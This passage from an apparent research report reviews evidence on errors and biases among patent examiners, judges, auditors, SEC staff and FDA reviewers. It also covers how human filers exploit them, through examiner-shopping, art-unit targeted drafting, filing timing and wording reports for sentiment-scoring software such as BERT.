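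Their work also estimates wrongful refusals, which court records can't show. According to *How well does patent screening work?*, a podcast episode about a later version of the paper, around a third of abandoned applications contain at least one valid claim. SWI (2024), in a policy report on patent quality, argues that wrongful refusals are more common than wrongful grants.

### Less time, more grants

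The USPTO gives examiners less time per application as they move up the federal pay scale. Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these promotions to study what happens when examiners have to hurry. They followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. They compared each examiner's decisions at different grades, so their results can't simply reflect lenient examiners reaching senior grades.

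The table shows the hours allowed in one of the simplest fields and one of the most complex, along with the average change in an examiner's grant rate since grade GS-7.

| Grade | Hours, compound tools | Hours, artificial intelligence | Change in grant rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | +3.8 |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | +7.7 |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | +11.5 |
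| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | +14.8 |
| GS-13, can sign some decisions alone | 11.0 | 25.3 | +16.8 |
| GS-14, can sign all decisions alone | 10.2 | 23.4 | +18.6 |

Accounting separately for years of experience reduces the total increase from 19 points to about 10. From GS-12 upwards, grant rates jump at each promotion, then tend to drift down as the examiner spends longer at that grade. Frakes and Wasserman think examiners gradually learn to write better rejections, until a promotion leaves them less time to do it.

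After promotion, a smaller share of examiners' rejections were for obviousness. These rejections take longer than others because the examiner often has to find several earlier documents and explain why a skilled person would have combined them. Examiners also supplied a smaller share of the prior art cited in the patents they granted, a rough sign that they were searching less.

To conclude that the extra grants were mistakes, Frakes and Wasserman have to assume that examiners with enough time decide correctly on average. If junior examiners are too strict, some of the extra grants went to applications that they would have wrongly refused. But the law gives some reason to think the extra grants were mistakes, because an examiner who can't state a ground for rejection must grant the patent, so running out of time favours the applicant. Decisions in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices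 apply similar standards and spend more on each application, also suggest error. Among US patents whose owners had also applied in both places, the share granted by both offices was 7 percentage points lower when a GS-14 examiner had handled the US application than when a GS-7 examiner had. The extra patents were therefore weaker than average, though Frakes and Wasserman acknowledge that they may not all have been invalid.

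One must also assume that lost time caused the change, and not something else about promotion. The last two promotions in the table let examiners sign decisions without a senior colleague, and each follows a period of closer checking. Patent Progress reports that allowances fall from about 32.5 to 27.5 percent of office actions during that period and rebound afterwards, so some of the increase at those grades may just be examiners relaxing. That doesn't explain the increases at lower grades, where formal oversight stays the same. Matcham and Schankerman object more generally that the promotion data can't separate incentives from motivation. In their model, junior examiners care more on average about getting decisions right, and invalid grants would be four times as common if examiners didn't care at all.

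These explanations call for different remedies, but a filer could exploit the pattern without knowing which is correct. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as many hours per application as a GS-7.

### The luck of the draw

Supervisors usually assign applications to examiners within an art unit almost at random. Supervisors told Lemley and Sampat (*Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes*) that most of them assign by the last digit of the application's serial number. The study followed nearly 10,000 applications filed in January 2001 and found that examiners with at least eight years' experience granted patents about 11 percentage points more often than those in their first two years. The patents they granted were also 13 points more likely to have been granted without a single rejection.

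Lemley and Sampat don't claim to know which group was right. If both groups receive similar applications, at least 11 in every 100 would have had a different result with the other kind of examiner. If each application also has one correct answer under the law, one of those two results must be wrong, so the two groups' error rates must average at least 5.5 percent, whichever group is better.

The European Patent Office's decisions suggest that the experienced US examiners were too generous. They were more likely than less experienced examiners to approve applications that the European office had rejected, but experience made no difference to approval of those it had granted. Of the 869 applications rejected in Europe, 525 became US patents. Lemley and Sampat are reluctant to treat European decisions as a gold standard, because critics say that office also grants patents too easily. Frakes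 and Wasserman later attributed most of the experience effect to promotions and to differences between examiners hired in different periods.

Examiners of similar seniority also differ. In Lemley and Sampat's data, the art unit alone accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in how many earlier patents an examiner cited, and adding the individual examiner raised that to 53 percent. According to *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), the legal scholar Douglas Lichtman found that the examiner's identity explained about two thirds of the variation in how rigorously claims were edited before grant. Specialists seem to be stricter, according to research by Cesare Righi and Timothy Simcoe cited in *The Patent Lottery* (2026). Each application normally gets only one examiner, so nobody can directly observe what another would have decided, but *The Patent Lottery*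 tries to estimate this with simulated examiners.

### Deadlines, long lists and future employers

Examiners earn credits towards an output target, and the office checks their totals every two weeks and at the end of each quarter. In *Procrastination in the Workplace*, Frakes and Wasserman (2016) found that examiners put off work until these deadlines, and did so more as soon as they began working from home. The rushed reviews mostly caused delay, because they needed revision in later rounds. This pattern is weaker evidence of false grants than the promotion study, but it has commercial uses. Juristat's *Examiners Who Procrastinate the Most* (2021) advertises a service that tracks how each examiner's chance of granting a patent changes at the end of a quarter.

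Examiners also earn more credit for early work on an application. According to GAO, a first office action earns 1.25 credits and a later one at most 0.5, even if the applicant has rewritten every claim in between. One examiner told GAO that four hours was not enough to re-examine a completely new set of claims.

Applicants must tell the patent office about relevant prior art they know of, but examiners make little use of what applicants submit. Christopher Cotropia, Lemley and Sampat found that examiners rely mainly on documents from their own searches when they reject a claim. More recently, the USPTO asked a test group of examiners to decide on patentability first and read the applicant's list afterwards. In preliminary results, about 93 percent left their first office action unchanged. The lists may have contained little of importance, or the examiners may have read them less carefully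 because they had already made up their minds.

When an applicant supplied more than 100 documents, examiners spent less than an hour on the list in about 29 percent of cases, or under 36 seconds per document, so they can hardly have read it. Examiners suspect that some applicants send long lists because they know examiners will barely read them. USPTO officials attribute the long lists to applicants' fear of being accused of hiding something.

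Examiners may also favour firms they would like to work for. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann's *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) found that examiners who left to join firms that handle patent applications had granted significantly more patents to those firms, and that much of this leniency extended to other prospective employers. The leniency toward other prospective employers makes it less likely that examiners and their eventual employers simply agreed on what deserves a patent. Later patents cited the resulting grants less often, which suggests lower quality but doesn't establish that they were invalid.

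### Which errors a filer could predict

The table sorts the main patterns by what a filer could learn in time from public records or from its own file.

| Condition | Could a filer see it in advance? | Evidence of false grants |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient examiner | Yes, from past decisions, once the office has assigned the application | Wide differences, but no proof of who is right |
| Senior examiner with less time | Partly, since patents show who needed a senior colleague's signature | The strongest, from promotions and foreign decisions |
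| Many related applications | Yes | High error rates in checks that were not random |
| Heavily amended claims in a late round | Yes | Mostly examiners' own accounts |
| Long list of prior art | Yes | Brief reading, with no measured effect on grants |
| End of a quarter | Yes, from the calendar | Mainly delay and rework |
| Unfamiliar technology or vocabulary | Partly | The USPTO's study of overturned patents |
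| Examiner hoping for a job with the filer's law firm | Rarely | More grants and fewer later citations |
| Momentary lapse by an examiner | No | Unknown |

An examiner's leniency is probably the easiest of these to measure. *Bigger and Better Patent Examiner Statistics* (Tu, 2019) continued a series of studies that began in 2012 with one on examiners' allowance rates. Economists also use leniency as a natural experiment. *Leniency Designs* (2025) explains how they estimate each examiner's usual grant rate, then compare firms that were assigned a strict examiner by chance with firms that were assigned a lenient one. The method works only if examiners really differ in leniency and assignment is close to random. Random assignment also protects the office, because applicants who know which examiners are lenient still can't request one. But applicants can try to influence which art unit receives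 the application, and they can adapt their arguments once they know the examiner's name.

An examiner's unfamiliarity with a technology is harder for a filer to observe but easier to influence, because the wording of an application affects which examiner receives it. Misclassification is common even when no filer tries to cause it. In a 2016 GAO survey, 75 percent of examiners said they had received misclassified applications. Examiners now say that reassigning one takes so long that they often examine it anyway.

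Nobody has measured what share of false grants comes from predictable conditions, and better prediction could reveal patterns in errors that now look random. *How Can Innovation Screening Be Improved?* compares examiners' decisions with machine-learning predictions to estimate how often each examiner grants an application that should have been rejected. Examiners with higher estimated rates of false grants also granted more patents that expired early, which suggests that the predictions at least partly reflect patent quality.

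## What sways judges, auditors and regulators

Researchers have tested what sways judges by handing out an invented case at a judicial conference, with one detail changed in half of the copies. If the two groups decide differently, the detail caused the difference, and researchers don't need to know which decision was right. They can rarely run the equivalent test on patent examiners by giving many of them the same application. Evidence about auditors and regulators comes almost entirely from records of real decisions, where causes are harder to separate.

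A drafter can use a bias only if something in the filing, or the moment of submitting it, brings the bias into play.

### Numbers that pull on judges

Many of the experiments come from two law professors, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Chris Guthrie, and a federal magistrate judge, Andrew Wistrich. For *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), they tested 167 federal magistrate judges. In one scenario, a delivery truck had badly injured the plaintiff and the truck's owner admitted liability, so the judges only had to set the damages. Half of them first ruled on a motion to dismiss the case for being worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. Nearly all rejected the frivolous motion, but they still awarded 29 percent less than the judges who never saw it.

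*Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2015) reviews this and later experiments and adds four new ones. The table shows how a single number changed the damages judges awarded.

| Judges | Number that some of them saw | Award without it | Award with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal magistrate judges | $75,000, in a motion to dismiss | $1,249,000 (mean) | $882,000 (mean) |
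| Administrative law judges | $415,300, won by someone on a court TV show | $6,250 (median) | $50,000 (median) |
| Ohio judges | $150,000, won by someone on a court TV show | $750,000 (median) | $500,000 (median) |
| Ohio judges | $10 million, won by someone on a court TV show | $750,000 (median) | $1,000,000 (median) |

Telling judges to ignore a number doesn't reliably stop it from influencing them. In one study, bankruptcy judges who knew that a loan's original interest rate was 21 percent set a higher new rate than judges who didn't know, even though the researchers had just reminded them that the Supreme Court considered the original rate irrelevant. In a German experiment, judges rolled two dice before sentencing an imaginary robber, and the total influenced the sentence.

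Rachlinski and colleagues favour an explanation of anchoring from the psychologists Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon, who asked people to estimate the weights of a raccoon and a giraffe. People who started with the raccoon gave the giraffe a lower weight in pounds, but the order made no difference when they estimated the giraffe's height or how many grand pianos would balance it. They knew how big a giraffe was, and the anchor affected only the conversion into pounds. A judge may similarly know how bad an injury is without having a stable way to turn it into dollars.

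If that is right, anchors affect how much a party gets more than whether it wins. They matter for damages, fines, fees and sentences, and less for a patent examiner's yes-or-no decision. Where they matter, a drafter can set them directly, because the filer chooses many of the numbers in the text.

Predicting the effect is harder than these results suggest. Rachlinski and colleagues found that judges awarded higher damages when the case materials mentioned a legal cap on them. Most of the increase came from the version in which the defendant brought up the cap, perhaps because this made the defendant sound worried. A defence lawyer who mentioned the cap to keep the award down could therefore have raised the award.

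In a real case, the opponent also proposes a number. Rachlinski and colleagues expect competing proposals to make awards more stable, but a post about the same research on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy argues that counter-anchors fail because people settle on one of the numbers available. The researchers also gave the Ohio judges a summary of three reasonable awards from other cases. This removed the difference between the median awards of judges who saw the $10 million figure and those who saw no figure, though other statistical tests found no significant effect of the $10 million figure in the first place. The $150,000 figure still lowered awards, and the summary raised them overall.

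The evidence from real cases is more limited because lawyers ask for more when injuries are worse, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the request from that of the injury. The best evidence comes from Maryland, where judges received sentencing recommendations that officials had miscalculated. The errors influenced the sentences, which suggests that judges responded to the recommended sentence and not only to the facts behind it.

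The unit in which judges state a sentence can also affect its length. Rachlinski and colleagues asked judges at a national conference to sentence a man who had stabbed a rival to death. Those who answered in years gave him 9.7 years on average, while those who answered in months gave him the equivalent of 5.5 years. A drafter may propose a sentence in either unit, but the law or the court's forms usually determine which unit the judge uses.

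The case judges have just decided also affects their next one, though not always in the same direction. Military judges gave an imaginary defendant 8.5 years for manslaughter when they sentenced him first, and 6.7 years when they had just sentenced someone else for a minor threat. The short sentence seems to have pulled the long one down. *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2017), a review of research on judges, describes a study of real sentences in Pennsylvania that found the reverse. Judges there who had recently dealt with very serious crimes gave sentences 25 percent shorter for lesser ones. A drafter doesn't control the court's calendar and wouldn't know which effect to expect.

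### Sympathy, wording and forbidden evidence

Facts about the people in a filing can also sway judges. In *Heart Versus Head* (Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie, 2015), judges interpreted the same law differently depending on whom it would help. One defendant's reason for entering the country illegally had no bearing on whether he had committed forgery, but judges read the forgery statute more generously when he had come to earn money for a sick daughter than when he had come to hunt down a member of a drug cartel.

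Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave federal judges a complex set of legal materials, varying whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether precedent favoured him. The defendant's character heavily influenced the decisions, but the precedent had no detectable effect.

A drafter can decide how much to say about a client's sick daughter, but can't invent one. Other facts, such as where the defendant lives, have to be in the filing. Minnesota judges set median punitive damages of $1 million against a polluter from their own state and $1.75 million against an otherwise identical one from Wisconsin.

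Drafters have more freedom with wording. Rachlinski and Wistrich report that bankruptcy judges' willingness to approve a reorganization plan depended on whether the materials described its results as gains or losses. Judges also reacted differently to a 0.1 percent chance of a forensic match than to a 1 in 1,000 chance, although the two are equal. In another experiment, judges found a well-qualified psychiatrist more credible when they had also read about a poorly qualified one. A filing could produce all of these effects without making a false statement.

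Inadmissible evidence can influence judges even after they exclude it. In one study, Arizona judges read about an alleged rape in which the defendant said the woman had consented. Of those who read only the admissible evidence, 49 percent convicted him. Others also read a remark about her sexual habits that state law bars from such trials. Most of them ruled it inadmissible, yet only 20 percent of that group convicted. A filer could exploit this by including material that the judge will have to strike, though this risks sanctions and an angry opponent.

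Judges resist some biases. Knowing that a police search had found something didn't change their answers about whether the police had good enough grounds for it. They also largely ignored apologies, so a drafter who added one would probably gain little. Rachlinski and Wistrich warn that researchers tend to look for judges' failings, and say that no study can estimate how many real cases these biases affect.

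Judges in the experiments also spend only minutes on a short summary, with nobody arguing the other side and nothing at stake. In real litigation they have more time and more help, so the effects may well be smaller.

### What judges read outside the filing

*User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning* (Thompson, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on Irish courts, chosen because Wikipedia had fewer than ten articles on Irish legal cases. The researchers matched 154 Irish Supreme Court decisions in pairs by area of law, year and how often judges had cited them, and law students and faculty wrote a summary of each decision. The researchers put one randomly chosen summary from each pair on Wikipedia and withheld the other. They then counted how often later judgments cited each decision, until the end of 2020.

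Having a Wikipedia article about a decision increased citations to it by about 0.12 a month, or 23 percent of the previous year's average, a result just short of conventional statistical significance. The increase came entirely from the High Court, which hears serious cases first and handles the most work. Its citations rose by 0.13 a month, or 66 percent relative to decisions without articles, and this result was highly significant. The Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court showed no effect. High Court citations fell during the experiment, probably in part because of the pandemic, but decisions with articles largely avoided the decline.

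Workload could plausibly explain the difference between the courts. The High Court had one judicial assistant for every 76 judgments, while the appeal courts had one for every 26. But the High Court also does different work, such as hearing witnesses, so the comparison doesn't prove that time pressure led anyone to use Wikipedia.

Thompson and colleagues also compared the wording of the summaries with the wording of judgments that cited the same decisions. Judgments resembled the published summaries more than the unpublished ones, even when the researchers left out direct quotations from the original cases. Some of these estimates were not statistically significant, so the evidence that Wikipedia changed how judges reasoned is weaker than the evidence that it changed what they cited.

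It isn't clear who was reading Wikipedia. Judges or their assistants may have looked cases up, or lawyers may have done so and used what they found in their briefs, which the researchers couldn't obtain. Thompson and colleagues lean towards the judges, because citations that supported the judge's conclusion increased and citations to cases the judge set aside did not. This evidence is weak because judges seldom cite a case to set it aside. The decisions in the study had on average 3 supporting citations each and 0.4 of the other kind, so an increase in the second kind would have been hard to detect.

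A filer could use this effect by changing what the adjudicator finds online, without changing the filing itself. If the effect came through lawyers, it also worked through the text of their briefs. The experiment used careful summaries written under academic supervision, and didn't measure whether anyone won or lost a case because of them. Wikipedia's editors made only minor copyediting and formatting changes to these summaries, but nobody has tested whether slanted ones would survive their editing.

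### Which judge, and when

The outcome of an asylum case can depend heavily on the judge. Rachlinski and Wistrich describe research by Jaya Ramji-Nogales and colleagues in which some US immigration judges granted asylum in a high percentage of cases and others almost never did, although the courts assign cases at random. As with lenient and strict patent examiners, the difference doesn't show which judges are right, and an applicant can use it only by adapting the filing after the court assigns a judge.

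Immigration judges may also avoid long runs of the same decision. Daniel Chen and colleagues found that after deciding a few cases in a row the same way, judges became more likely to decide the next one differently, as if a run of identical answers must be a mistake. An applicant doesn't know how the judge decided the previous few cases and can't choose a place in the queue.

The most famous finding about timing comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011), for which Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso recorded when judges on two Israeli parole boards took their two daily food breaks. The judges heard about 22 cases a day and spent around six minutes on each. They granted about 65 percent of requests at the start of a session, fewer as it went on, and about 65 percent again after the next break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that tired or hungry judges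 fall back on refusal, the easier decision. They also considered whether judges had an unspoken quota of approvals for each session.

Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected that the parole boards did not hear cases in random order. The boards tended to hear prisoners with lawyers early in a session and those without lawyers late, and prisoners with lawyers succeeded about twice as often. Some of the decline in approvals over a session would therefore appear even if the judges never tired.

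The judges also influenced when each session ended, which creates a statistical problem. If granting parole takes longer than refusing it, a session with many refusals has room for more cases, so the twelfth or thirteenth case will usually come from a session full of refusals. A judge who expects a long hearing may also take a break first, which moves a likely approval to the start of the next session. Either process would make the approval rate fall during a session even if hunger had no effect.

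Economists who later used the same kind of variation to study reoffending found a similar but weaker pattern, so the effect may be real but smaller. Prisoners could do little about it anyway, because the board sets the order of cases. If Weinshall-Margel and Shapard are right, having a lawyer matters more than the time of day.

### Auditors and their inspectors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects some of each large US audit firm's work every year. It records a Part I.A deficiency when an auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. According to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, inspectors found such deficiencies in 8 percent of the Big Four audits they examined in 2025, down from 20 percent in 2024 and 26 percent in 2023. Deloitte and Ernst & Young each had a rate of 5 percent,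 PricewaterhouseCoopers 9 percent and KPMG 13 percent. Two smaller firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34 and 33 percent. Inspectors found faults in 66 percent of the brokerage firm audits they examined, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

These rates don't apply to audits in general. Inspectors choose most audits because they look risky, and only some at random. If risky audits contain more faults, the rate among all audits is lower than the rate among those inspected. The samples are also small. Accounting Today, in *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*, reports 6 deficient audits out of 64 for PricewaterhouseCoopers, so one audit changes the firm's rate by about 1.6 percentage points. A deficient audit means only that the auditor hadn't done enough to know whether the company's accounts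 were right.

The sudden improvement has attracted suspicion. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) calculates that the trend since 2022 would have led to a rate of 17 percent in 2025, or 14 percent without the 2022 figures. According to the article, audits had been improving, but the PCAOB has not explained the acceleration, even though it published a staff study of the previous year's smaller gain. By then, most of the board's members were new. Its budget fell by 9 percent and its staff by about 5 percent, according to Canadian Accountant. Better audits and gentler inspections would both lower the rate, and readers can't distinguish the two from the published figures.

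The rates show how often auditors accepted too little evidence, but not which features of a company's documents led them to accept it, so they do not help a drafter decide what to write. A company can choose its auditor and might prefer a firm with a poor record, but that choice is separate from drafting.

### Busy staff at the SEC

Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have a busy season because more than 70 percent of the companies that report to them end their financial year in December. *How Busyness Influences SEC Compliance Activities* (Gunny and Hermis, 2019) found that busy staff sent companies fewer comment letters, the written questions that follow a review, and took longer to send them. But the staff concentrated on the most serious failures to comply, and the study found no evidence that they missed serious problems more often when busy. This is more reassuring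 than the study of patent examiners, who granted more patents when promotions left them less time. The reassurance is limited, though, because serious problems that nobody noticed would be hard for researchers to count.

Workload seems to matter more once the SEC suspects wrongdoing. *The Impact of SEC Case Backlog on Investigations* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) reports that when an SEC office had a large backlog, the firms it punished paid smaller penalties and had to make fewer changes to their governance. However, backlogs depend on other cases, and a firm has little control over when the SEC reaches its own.

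Companies have limited control over when they file. The end of the financial year determines when an annual report is due, and most companies already file in the busy season. A company that wants to sell new shares has more choice of date, but a busy SEC office may keep it waiting. After the US government shutdown in autumn 2025, the SEC had a backlog of more than 1,000 registration statements, the documents companies file before selling securities. First comments on new ones took about 70 days, and the wait took months to fall to around 30. The SEC also keeps its criteria for choosing which filings to review secret, as PwC notes in *The SEC Filing Review Process*, so a company can't easily tell whether its timing reduced scrutiny or it would have received little anyway.

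A lasting staff shortage would be different, because every filer would benefit without having to time its filings. Law professors who call themselves the "Shadow SEC" described a "dramatic, and worrisome, decline" in comment letters in 2025 and blamed staff cuts, according to *SEC Review* (2025). Fewer letters could mean that more errors get through, but the count alone doesn't show whether the missing letters would have raised anything important.

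### Drug approvals before a deadline

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed drugs under deadlines since the early 1990s, when drug companies began paying fees towards the cost of its reviews. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues at Harvard reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later. According to the trade publication MM+M, 14 percent of the 97 drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 3 percent of 216 others. This difference is based on about 20 drugs with problems, and FDA officials disputed the study's data in a letter to the journal.

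Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) used a more detailed dataset and again found that approvals piled up before deadlines, and that these approvals had higher rates of market withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. One objection is that difficult drugs take longer to review. If the FDA approves straightforward drugs early, the doubtful ones will still be waiting at the deadline, and they would cause more problems even if nobody had rushed.

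*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) examines drug approvals around informal deadlines, such as the end of a month or the days before a national holiday. In data from the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.6 percent of approvals came in December, about twice the share expected from an even spread over the year. Drugs approved in these surges had more reported harms, including deaths. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to "desk-clearing", in which regulators hurry to finish files before a break and review them less strictly.

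Holidays partly answer the objection about difficult drugs, because holiday dates don't depend on how hard a drug is to assess. But an agency might still leave its hardest decisions until the end of the year. Reports of harm also depend on how many people take a drug and how closely doctors monitor those patients.

A drug company could try to exploit the pattern by timing its application, because it decides when to submit and can estimate when the review will end. It has little to gain from the formal deadline, because every application faces one. Aiming for December might mean holding back a finished application for months, losing sales and patent life. The studies also compare approved drugs only with other approved drugs, so a company with a weak application can't learn from them how many of the drugs approved in a rush would otherwise have been refused.

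## How human filers already exploit adjudicators

Knowing that some patent examiners are lenient helps applicants only to a limited extent, because the patent office assigns the examiner, usually almost at random within an art unit. Some companies still seem to have tried to influence the assignment. *Can firms avoid tough patent examiners through examiner‐shopping?* (Barber and Diestre, 2022) examines one method, which relies on the lists of earlier patents that applicants send to the office.

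### Shopping for an examiner

Patent applicants list the prior art they know of in an information disclosure statement. They can file one before the office picks an examiner and file more later. Every US patent names the examiner who granted it, so a list of cited patents also identifies examiners who have handled similar inventions. Barber and Diestre argue that these citations influence who gets the new application. A company that wants a lenient examiner would therefore first cite patents that lenient examiners had handled, and save those that tough examiners had handled until after the office had picked an examiner. The office would still receive a complete and accurate list.

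Barber and Diestre found this pattern in a sample of 9,763 applications from 2000 to 2006. It was most common among companies that were developing strategically important technologies and faced patent thickets, in which so many patents overlap that a company may need permission from several owners to sell one product. These companies had the most to gain from an easy grant. The pattern also appeared mainly in fields where patent lawsuits were rare. Lenient examiners usually grant weaker patents, which courts are more likely to find invalid, so getting a lenient examiner carries a risk in fields where rivals sue. Weak patents survive in fields where rivals seldom sue, and they make the thicket denser.

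Companies could produce some of this pattern without planning it. They know their own earlier patents from the start and may find other people's only later, perhaps when a foreign patent office sends its search results. If a company's own patents came from lenient examiners, its early citations would favour those examiners. That wouldn't easily explain why the pattern was stronger where lawsuits were rare. But a company in a patent thicket has more patents to find, so it could cite some of them late for innocent reasons.

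It's also unclear how often the tactic worked, and there is better evidence that companies tried to get lenient examiners than that they succeeded. Citations can't affect the choice of examiner where supervisors assign applications at random. *The Patent Examiner Sweepstakes* (2023) treats assignment as random when it measures how an examiner's strictness affects a patent's later value. But citations may still have influenced some supervisors, or the staff who chose the art unit.

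### Writing for an art unit

In late 2020 the USPTO replaced the classification system it had used for a century to route applications, so results from 2000 to 2006 may no longer apply. The change may have made wording more important. Law360's *6 ways to guide applications under new patent classification* argues that the new system gives lawyers more opportunity to direct an application to a particular art unit through careful drafting.

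Lawyers openly discuss this practice, which Crouch calls targeted drafting. In an article about avoiding rejections of AI inventions as the kind of thing a patent can't cover, the law firm Mintz (2021) described targeted drafting as possibly one of the most important considerations in drafting, and one that few practitioners think about. The article also recommended naming the industries where the invention would be useful and explaining its advantages over existing systems. An examiner would probably welcome that information, and it might also change which examiner reads the application.

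Several companies sell software that helps patent lawyers influence which art unit, or group of examiners, reviews an application. Patent Bots' *Where would you rather be?* advertises a tool that predicts which art units will receive a draft and shows the words in the claims behind each prediction. The lawyer can then amend the claims and run the prediction again. Patent Bots (2026) announced in May that its proofreading tools in Microsoft Word now include a summary of the prediction, because lawyers tended to overlook the step. LexisNexis' *Strategic Drafting With Patent Analytics Tools* says that its PatentAdvisor software can suggest language to include or omit when a draft seems headed for a difficult art unit. In September 2026, Juristat released a predictor that combines keyword matching with a language model, and it calls its analysis the most accurate on the market.

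These are vendors' claims, and nobody seems to have published an independent test. Patent Bots illustrates the benefit with two art units, one granting 5 percent of applications and the other 79 percent. But art units examine different kinds of invention. If one receives mostly unpatentable business schemes and the other mostly sound electronics, their grant rates would differ even if all their examiners applied the same standard, and moving an application from one to the other would not improve its chances. A proper test would take comparable inventions, word half of the applications for a favourable unit, and compare the results. It would also have to check whether the rewording had narrowed the patent claims, because a narrower application might have succeeded on its merits.

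A tool could predict art units perfectly and still be useless to a company whose valve will go to the same unit however its lawyers describe it. Steering an application toward a particular art unit can help only inventions that plausibly belong in more than one field, and nobody has published how many do.

### Scoring the examiner

Once the patent office has assigned an application to an examiner, the lawyer can look up the examiner's score on PatentAdvisor. The score runs from 0 to 99 and is based on factors such as the examiner's allowance rate, years of service and number of pending applications, but PatentAdvisor doesn't disclose the exact formula. Scores up to 2.5 are green, for the easiest examiners, scores of 6 or more are red, and those in between are yellow. *The Impact of Prosecution Length on Infringement Outcomes in Patent Litigation*, a study of patents in US court cases by the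 law firm Baker Botts, reports that green examiners allowed 83.2 percent of applications on average, yellow examiners 65.9 percent and red examiners 42.7 percent. These differences don't validate the score, because it is partly based on allowance rates.

Scorecards can also mislead their users. IP Author's *Prosecution Insights* (2026) shows one for an application called "Happiness Indicator System", filed in April 2016. The examiner had granted 76 percent of resolved applications (658 of 870), and the scorecard gives this one the same chance of being granted. But it was in its thirteenth round of office actions after ten years, so it was very unlikely to have had the same chance as a typical new case. The scorecard also reports that the examiner's grant rate is about 20 percentage points higher after an interview with the applicant. Some of that difference may arise because applicants ask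 for interviews when they are already close to agreement.

Knowing a patent examiner's record can help an honest applicant, who might learn that the examiner wants more detail about how an invention works. A lawyer who uses the record to decide which weak claims to leave in is exploiting the examiner.

### Trying again

A patent applicant with a tough examiner or a weak case can pay for another round of examination on the same application or file a continuation. A continuation keeps the original filing date, so anything that became public after that date doesn't count against it. There is no fixed limit on the number of continuations, although late ones have carried an extra fee since 2025.

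Each further round on a single application usually narrows the patent's claims. Applicants respond to rejections by adding conditions to their claims, and the average main claim grew by about 53 words between filing and allowance in 2022, according to Juristat figures cited by Baker Botts. A competitor can escape a claim by avoiding any one of its conditions, so longer claims tend to be narrower. Among patents that courts ruled on, 62 percent of those granted without a rejection or other office action were found infringed, compared with 45 percent of those with five or more office actions. This relationship almost disappeared with the toughest examiners, though that group had only 501 cases.

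Continuations let applicants avoid much of this trade-off. A company can accept the narrow claims the examiner will grant and argue for the broad ones in a continuation, while already holding a patent. It can also wait to see what competitors sell and write new claims that cover those products, as long as the original application described the invention well enough. Both practices are lawful, and an inventor who described several inventions in one application has a good reason to claim them separately. But persistence favours the applicant, who can try again after a refusal, while a grant ends the argument over the granted claims.

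The USPTO's own checks offer some evidence of how applicants benefit from this. The error rate for continuing applications was clearly above the general rate only when the count included double patenting. That is more consistent with applicants getting duplicate patents from families of applications than with applicants wearing examiners down, although the error rates also include wrongful rejections.

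### Writing for machines that read

Patent applicants have to infer from past decisions what an examiner will accept. Companies that issue financial reports had a much easier task once a list of words that counted against them was published.

Investors increasingly use software to read the annual and quarterly reports that US companies file with the SEC. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, studied how companies responded. They counted a download as a machine's if it came from a known web crawler or from an internet address that downloaded more than 50 companies' filings in one day. By this measure, machine downloads grew from about 361,000 in 2003 to 165 million in 2016, when they made up 78 percent of all downloads. Five of the ten heaviest downloaders were hedge funds known for algorithmic trading. Companies whose earlier filings had many machine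 downloads made their new ones easier for software to process, for instance by marking tables properly, which was presumably harmless.

Companies also changed the words in their financial reports. Researchers had long measured the tone of these reports with a general list of negative words from Harvard, but almost three quarters of those words, such as "liability", aren't usually negative in finance. In 2011 Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list made for financial documents. It became the leading list for software that scores their tone, so companies could see which words would lower their scores.

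To test whether companies used this knowledge, Cao and colleagues compared more than 300,000 filings from before and after 2011. Companies had better news to report as the economy recovered from the financial crisis, so the researchers accounted for this by comparing companies with many machine readers to companies with few. Suppose, using invented figures, that the first group goes from 17 negative words per thousand to 14, and the second from 17 to 15. The recovery should have affected both groups, so it can explain the fall of 2 but not the first group's extra fall of 1. This method assumes the groups would otherwise have moved together, as they did until 2011.

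After 2011 the groups diverged. For each standard deviation of additional machine readership, companies cut about one more of the list's negative words per thousand, from an average of about 16. They didn't cut the negative words on the older Harvard list, so better news alone probably doesn't explain the change. "Restatement", "misstatement", "declined" and "omitted" were among the words that became rarer, with falls of 10 to 35 percent. The result held in Cao and colleagues' 2022 draft when they accounted for the possibility that companies had fewer restatements, restructurings and forced departures of chief executives to report.

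A second test involved BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 for anyone to download. BERT takes account of how words relate to one another in a sentence. This makes it much less transparent than a list of bad words to avoid, but a company could still run a draft through it and see how the draft scored. Over the next year or so, companies whose investors were better equipped to use AI reduced the share of sentences that BERT would classify as negative, relative to other companies. It is less certain that they tested drafts this way, because Cao and colleagues mention only anecdotal reports of investor-relations departments doing so.

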